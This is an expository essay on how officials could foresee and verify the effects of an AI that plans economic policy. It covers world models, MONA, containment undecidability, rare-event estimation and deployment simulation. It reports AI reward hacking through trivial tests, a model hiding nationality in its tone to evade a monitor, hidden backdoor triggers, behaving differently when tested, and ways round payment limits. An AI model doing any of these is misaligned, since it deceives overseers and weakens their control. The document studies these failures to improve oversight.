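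The guarantee, though, covers only programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of one type of chip running Linux. A library could still return wrong answers or fail in ways the tests never looked for. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the project, but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that a proof applies only to its own model and specification, and that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification services, but real attacks support their point. Attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs hadn't modelled.

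Even so, software is among the easiest things to model. Engineers specify what each chip instruction should do and then build the chip to do it, and a program doesn't change its behaviour when somebody publishes a proof about it. The economy has no such specification, and people may well respond to a published guarantee, for example by lending recklessly to a government that has proved it will stay solvent.

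### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs from software to an AI's effects on the world. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

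The ministry's rule that public debt must never pass 80% of national income shows how the parts fit together. Let $d_t$ be debt in year $t$ as a percentage of national income, $r$ the interest rate, $g$ the growth rate and $b$ new borrowing before interest, also as a percentage of income. Then

$$d_{t+1} = d_t\,\frac{1+r}{1+g} + b$$

The equation and any assumptions about growth are the world model, the 80% limit is the specification, and the verifier checks the arithmetic. Suppose debt starts at 60%, interest is 3% and the government borrows 1% a year. If growth is 2%, debt reaches 77% after ten years and stays within the limit. If growth is 1%, it reaches 84%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but whether debt stays within the limit depends on a growth rate that nobody can forecast ten years ahead.

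Officials could ask for a plan that doesn't need the forecast. Suppose the government must run a surplus of 2% before interest in any year that starts with debt above 75%. If growth never falls below 1%, any year that starts with debt at or below 77.5% also ends at or below 77.5%. Debt therefore stays within the limit forever, however good and bad years alternate. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, because they doubt that a model of people could be both readable and highly accurate. The world model allows a range of behaviour, and the verifier has to show that the limit holds for all of it.

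But somebody still has to choose the range. If the economy shrinks by 3% in a year that starts with debt at 75%, debt rises to almost 81%, and many economies shrank by more than 3% in 2020. The proof also assumes that interest rates stay at 3% and that a government can run a surplus during a crisis.

The world model is the hardest part to get right. A verifier of finished proofs can be a few hundred lines of code that experts have examined thoroughly. Specifications are harder, since "no serious harm" is far more difficult to define than a debt ratio, but officials can at least debate what they want. The world model has to include every effect that could violate the specification, and the verifier can't detect a missing one. Accuracy under ordinary conditions isn't enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that a world model's safety can't be inferred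 from its predictive accuracy alone, because faulty observations, memory or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics are at level 4. They accept that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model of the world economy by hand, and suggest using AI to help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. With either approach, officials would have to check the model as well as the plan, though they could at least test the model against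 past data.

### The chaos objection

Landgrebe and Smith would reply that nobody can build such a model for a complex system. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a similar objection, that chaos may make a sufficiently accurate model impossible even in principle, and give several answers to it.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for $n$ steps will be safe with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This guarantee may be too weak to be useful for long plans. With a 1% chance of error each month, the guaranteed probability that a ten-year plan is safe is only about 30%. To raise it to 99%, the monthly chance of error would have to be no more than about 1 in 12,000, and officials would need some way of knowing that it was.

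They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This is their weakest answer, because a planner can keep to the parts of the world it understands, but a verifier must model everything relevant that the AI might do.

Their last answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is right, and a good reason to write the assumptions down even when no proof is available. But some methods need weaker assumptions than others. For example, officials don't have to model the economy to know that the ministry can cancel a retraining scheme after a year.

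Progress has been fastest where the models are best. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on this approach. The programme began in 2024 in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". Its director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce proofs at scale, with cybersecurity as the first application. One precedent is an American military project in which verified software on a helicopter withstood sustained attacks by testers.

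ARIA hopes to move on to power grids, medical devices and transport, which combine software with fairly well-understood physics. For economic and climate models, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. That would catch a plan whose wage forecast contradicts its tax forecast, but not one whose forecasts are consistent with each other but wrong.

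### Who can foresee the effects

Officials could sort the plan's effects by who can foresee them. Both they and the AI can foresee some effects, such as the number of people reaching retirement age or the cost of the retraining scheme. Officials can check these by making their own forecasts.

The effects that only the AI can foresee are more worrying, because officials might approve something that the AI knows to be harmful. A chaotic system may have few such effects. By the horizon formula, if errors double every two days and the AI's data is a thousand times more accurate than the officials', the AI can forecast about 20 days (ten doublings) further ahead than they can. That is about half a percent of a ten-year plan, but it might be enough for a quick move, such as selling the government's bonds before a crash that only the AI can foresee.

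The gap is also larger where errors grow slowly. If errors in some part of the economy doubled every six months, the same thousandfold advantage would give the AI five more years. A better model could widen the gap further, unless the officials had one too. They may be able to get one cheaply, since Alexander reports that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the leading specialised AI forecasting systems.

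In software and engineering, the gap between what an AI can foresee and what people can check may be far larger, because the AI's predictions often don't suffer from growing errors. A computer can repeat a calculation exactly, so a programmer may know what a program will do at its billionth step. Suppose an AI writes a payment program that works normally until somebody enters one particular 128-bit number, and the code contains only a scrambled version of that number. The AI knows exactly what will happen when the number is entered. Testers who overlook the hidden check and try a trillion numbers a second would need about five billion billion years for an even chance of finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that somebody could hide a trigger in an AI model in a similar way. But proofs also work best in software and engineering. Officials could refuse any payment program without a proof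 that it pays only the right person for every possible input, and no one could supply that proof for a program with a hidden trigger that misdirects payments.

Other effects are ones that neither the AI nor its overseers can foresee. The AI can't intend a harm it doesn't foresee, but its plan may still cause it. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and chemists only worked out in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Regulators could not have discovered this by questioning the manufacturers' motives or checking their reasoning. Officials can limit the damage from such surprises only by restricting how large, fast and irreversible a change can be until people have seen its effects.

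### Approving one step at a time

The ministry could approve the plan in stages. It could try the retraining scheme in one region, build one port before signing the contract for the second, and let the AI continue only if the results so far were acceptable. Like any steering by feedback, this works only if the results arrive before the damage spreads. It also assumes that the AI doesn't use the early stages to make the later ones look better than they are.

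Barak and Edelman considered a version of this problem in which an AI programmer that writes its own tests might deliberately write a faulty one, accept a low score for it, and then earn high scores on later tasks. They thought the worry unfounded, because developers would reward the AI for each task separately. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens if developers don't reward each task separately.

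In one experiment, researchers had a language model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action partly for the rewards that come later, so the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

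The remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what the AI learns to maximise at step $i$:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Under MONA, the AI receives only the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and an approval score $r^A_i$, the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The AI gains nothing from setting up a later success that the overseer didn't foresee. Under the same scoring as before, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

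In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't detect it. Under MONA, the model didn't signal nationality, and its score was about the highest possible without using nationality.

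The method fails if approval depends on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval score on decisions a separate, fixed model made from the summaries, the hidden signals came back. A ministry could still use results to decide whether to stop a plan, but rewarding the AI for them would encourage it to produce good-looking results by any means.

MONA still requires foresight, because the overseer has to judge how useful each step will be. But it limits the AI to strategies that the overseer finds convincing, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise every bad one. In a simple grid world, the researchers found that even quite inaccurate approval could produce good behaviour, as long as they let the AI look a suitable number of steps ahead.

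MONA also makes an AI give up good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They don't recommend the method for today's systems and think more monitoring is a better choice. MONA also can't stop an AI from manipulating whoever approves its steps, or prevent a single harmful step, so each step has to be too small to do unacceptable damage by itself.

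Reviewing small steps takes a lot of officials' time. If the AI proposed 100 steps a day and each took half an hour to review, the ministry would need about seven full-time reviewers. They would probably start approving steps without reading them closely, especially if the first thousand had been harmless. A rival government that let its AI act without review would move faster, and in a bank run any delay can be harmful.

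### How well overseers foresee AI itself

Overseers also have to judge how capable the next AI will be, because that determines how closely they need to watch it. Such forecasts have a poor record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts were closer but still too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. The best score had reached 94% by September.

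Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so the errors weren't all in the same direction. But Alexander writes that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, although their methods work well in other fields. Ammann explains that AI also advanced faster than ARIA's programme had expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools.

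Forecasters could correct a consistent error by raising their estimates, but they can't know when progress will slow down, and the raised estimates may then be too high. It is safer for overseers to use rules that don't depend on the forecast, such as requiring stronger checks once a model passes a measured threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed another such rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). As part of a proposed law, the leading AI companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give people some time to see what the new model does now, without having to predict what it will do in five years.

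How much they would see depends on the problem. If a fault appears at random about once a year, it has a 15–22% chance of appearing during the wait. If a company runs 100 copies of the model and the faults are independent, at least one fault is almost certain to appear in that time. But extra copies don't speed up effects that take years to build up, such as staff forgetting how to do the work that AI has taken over.

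The delay would also slow development. If a new generation would otherwise take six months and no work could continue during the two or three months of waiting, development would take a third to a half longer, as would any medical or scientific advances that depended on it. A company or country that ignored the rule would gain on those that obeyed it. The delay would also be of little use unless evaluators had good ways to test the model in that time.

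## Checking the AI system itself

Evaluators testing a new model have to forecast how it will behave in use. A trained network that exchanges messages with people and other programs is itself a complex system, so this forecast can fail for some of the same reasons that economic forecasts do.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing partly at random. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the text as a random path, in which each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. An unlikely early choice can therefore change the rest of an answer. There are also far too many paths to list. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards, could write about $10^{47}$ different sequences of ten tokens.

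People react to what the model writes, and their reactions become part of its next input. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions may have caused some of this variation.

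Evaluators have a great advantage over economists because they can copy an AI and put every copy in the same situation. The finance ministry could ask its AI the same question 10,000 times and count the bad answers. But it can't copy the banks, unions and taxpayers that the AI will deal with later, so its tests have to imitate them.

### The undecidability argument

Some computer scientists argue that no method of checking could ever be good enough. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases this claim on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop.

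Suppose someone had a program, Halt, that could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. They could then write a second program that reads any program's code, uses Halt to find out whether that program stops when it reads its own code, and does the opposite. When given its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so Halt can't exist.

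Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to harm:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm could always tell whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops and harms nobody if T runs forever.
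4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops on I.
5. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist either.

Rice's theorem generalises this. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

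### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, a class of simple idealised computers with five internal states, shows this. One of these machines runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. In 2016, about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled all the remaining cases in 2024.

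Alfonseca and colleagues also demand a lot of the checker, which must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. If it were allowed to reject some harmless programs, it could avoid approving any harmful ones. For example, a ministry could refuse every payment program that comes without a proof of safety. It would lose some good software, but the halting problem wouldn't prevent it from applying this rule.

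Alfonseca and colleagues reply that proofs work only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way couldn't help with epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem. They also acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without such proofs and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

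The theorem limits the AI as well. An AI building a more capable successor would have no general way to check whether an arbitrary design would keep the AI's aims. Like the ministry, it would have to choose a design it could prove something about.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building a system from parts that all have a required property, and joining them only in ways that preserve it, so that the whole system has it too. The paper's main example is the property of always stopping. A standard neural network has this property because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each output. An AI agent may not, because it runs a network in a loop until the network signals that it has finished, which may never happen. Adding a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps guarantees that the agent stops.

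If a system always stops and its inputs have a maximum length, evaluators could in principle check its behaviour by trying every input. But even a 100-character message has about $10^{241}$ possible versions at eight bits per character, far too many to try. Melo and colleagues accept that such testing is impractical and that a system that always stops may still do harm. The counter stops only the AI's own computation, so if the AI's last step is to sign for a foreign loan, the country still owes the money.

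Another proposal is a filter that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The hard part is writing the rules. To judge a ten-year plan by its results, the filter would need the same forecast that officials can't make.

### What a clean test record shows

Without a proof, evaluators have to rely on testing. If an AI fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

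$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million event would occur about 2,500 times a day.

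The runs must also be independent. Suppose the ministry asks 100 different questions 30 times each, and the AI always fails on one kind of question that makes up 1 in 200 of those it will face. There is a 61% chance that none of the 100 questions is of that kind. The ministry could then conclude from 3,000 clean runs that the AI fails on at most 1 in 1,000 questions, when it actually fails on 1 in 200.

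The bound also no longer holds if real use differs from the tests. An AI that handles last year's tax returns perfectly may fail when the tax schedule changes, or when taxpayers learn how to trick it. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Estimating what tests never show

Researchers have found ways to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, even if the model hadn't yet given one. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions. Let $p$ be the probability of a bad answer to the riskiest question in a set. They found that $-\ln p$ tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the set becomes ten times larger. For example, if $p$ is 0.01% for 100 questions and 0.1% for 1,000, then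 $-\ln p$ has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it continues to fall at that rate, $p$ will be about 0.6% for 10,000 questions and 2% for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%, and some of the other forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, so it can account for heavier use of the system but not for new kinds of use.

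Yang and colleagues estimate how often a model will do something rare in response to a single prompt. They alter a copy of the model so that it does the rare thing often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $\Phi(y_i)$ is 1 if output $y_i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $p$ is the output's probability under the original model, and $q$ is its probability under the altered copy. If the copy shows the behaviour in half of its runs, and the original is ten million times less likely to produce each of those outputs, the estimated rate is 1 in 20 million.

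This method took on average less than an 800th of the computing that ordinary sampling would have needed for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. In tests on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. The larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the rarest events were simple, such as certain tokens appearing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar correction but makes harmful outputs more common by adjusting the model's internal activity instead of its weights.

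Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause it partway through many answers, make extra copies of the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, and drop some of the others. They then weight each answer to correct for the copying. They proved that the estimate is right on average however they choose which answers to copy, though a poor choice makes it less precise. They can also reuse the same answers if the definition of harmful later changes.

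*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that some of these methods often find no example of a very rare behaviour and put its probability at zero, while another tends to put it too high. In tests on very small models, the best choice depended on how serious an underestimate would be. A ministry deciding whether an AI may run the payment system should presumably prefer an estimate that is too high. The ministry would still have to name the behaviour first, since none of these methods looks for failures nobody has thought of.

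### Rehearsing a release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour against what happened after its release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about which tools the new model had used. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

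Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all kinds of misbehaviour. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts also measured, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

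The method did less well against a simple forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average, partly because many rates had hardly changed. Its worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when there were 35.2. Calculator hacking is a way of cheating in training that carried over into use. Most of the large errors came from poor imitations of the tools the model uses. With perfect imitations, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

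Using real conversations also made the model much less likely to identify the situation as a test. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI now uses the method alongside its other checks. Outsiders can use it too. OpenAI reports surprisingly accurate predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, though Williams and colleagues found them weaker than predictions from private data.

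This is a good way to forecast common misbehaviour in a familiar job. The study aimed to catch new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations, so it would probably miss a one-in-a-million disaster. The finance ministry also has no records of an earlier AI managing its economy. It could collect some by first giving the AI a small task, but they would be little help in predicting how the AI would act with much more power.

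### The same mistake or a different one

Overseers also need to know whether an AI's failures follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones with a standard formula:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the right fuel tax is 10 cents a litre. An AI that always recommends 14 cents has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. An AI that recommends 6 cents half the time and 14 cents the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues measure the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

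Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family programming tasks and questions on science, general knowledge and AI safety, and ran most of these at least 30 times. In general, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were less consistent but about as accurate.

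Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at heading for the right target than at reaching it reliably.

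Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They add that AIs may still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that people trained them to have.

The LessWrong user RobertM objects in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that this is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Variance can still make up a high share of the error in an AI that rarely errs, and a scheming AI could behave well whenever anyone was measuring it. The researchers replied that consistent scheming would count as bias, but agreed that they had overstated some implications. Another reader pointed out that a perfect player of a game that rewards random choices, such as matching pennies, would look inconsistent.

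*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link with reasoning length may come from the questions instead of the models, because longer arguments can make more of the possible answers seem plausible. Even then, overseers could treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign. The hot mess paper also tested models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models handle much longer tasks. Its results are useful evidence about ordinary mistakes on long tasks, but weak evidence about whether a more capable AI would seek power.

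Overseers should respond differently to the two patterns. Suppose an AI gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, either because it always fails on the same tenth of them or because every answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong:

| Method | Errors if it fails on the same questions | Errors if it fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three answers | 10% | 2.8% |
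| Majority of five answers | 10% | 0.9% |

To distinguish the two cases, the ministry would have to ask each question more than once. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number and leaves bias unchanged. Averaging doesn't help after an irreversible action, so the ministry would have to compare the AI's answers before acting on any of them.

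A consistent fault is easy to reproduce and study once found. If nobody finds it, every copy of the AI may make the same mistake on the same day. Inconsistent faults are harder to track down but less likely to affect every copy at once. They would also hinder an AI trying to seize power, because its copies might fail to keep to one secret plan through hundreds of steps.

### Aims, limits and acts

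If officials knew an AI's aims, they might not need to predict its individual acts. People can predict that a chess engine will win without predicting its moves, because its programmers gave it that aim. Programmers don't give a language model an aim in this way. Training shapes its behaviour, and it may not have a single stable aim. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers almost every time. This was one of the least consistent cases they saw.

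Tendencies are easier to predict. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They used a smaller test to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points where the smaller test had given no warning because the good choice was always more likely. They acknowledge that a model may act differently without a list of options. The instructions also affected its choices, so these results describe how it tends to behave in a given role, which may not be how it would behave with more freedom. Methods that infer an AI's world model from its choices have a different limitation, because they show what the AI expects but not what it wants.

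It is also hard to predict what an AI will be unable to do. Even a hundred failures at a task don't prove that an AI can't do it, since a single success would prove that it can. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Limits that people impose are easier to predict, because a proof only has to cover the simple software around the AI. If engineers prove that the ministry's payment system rejects any transfer above $1 million without an official's signature, officials don't have to predict which large transfers the AI will attempt. They would also need a limit on the daily total, or the AI could make a thousand smaller transfers. The proof also wouldn't stop the AI from persuading an official to sign. A year of good performance would be weak evidence that the ministry could safely raise the limit to $100 million, because the AI would never have had the chance to misuse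 such a large sum.
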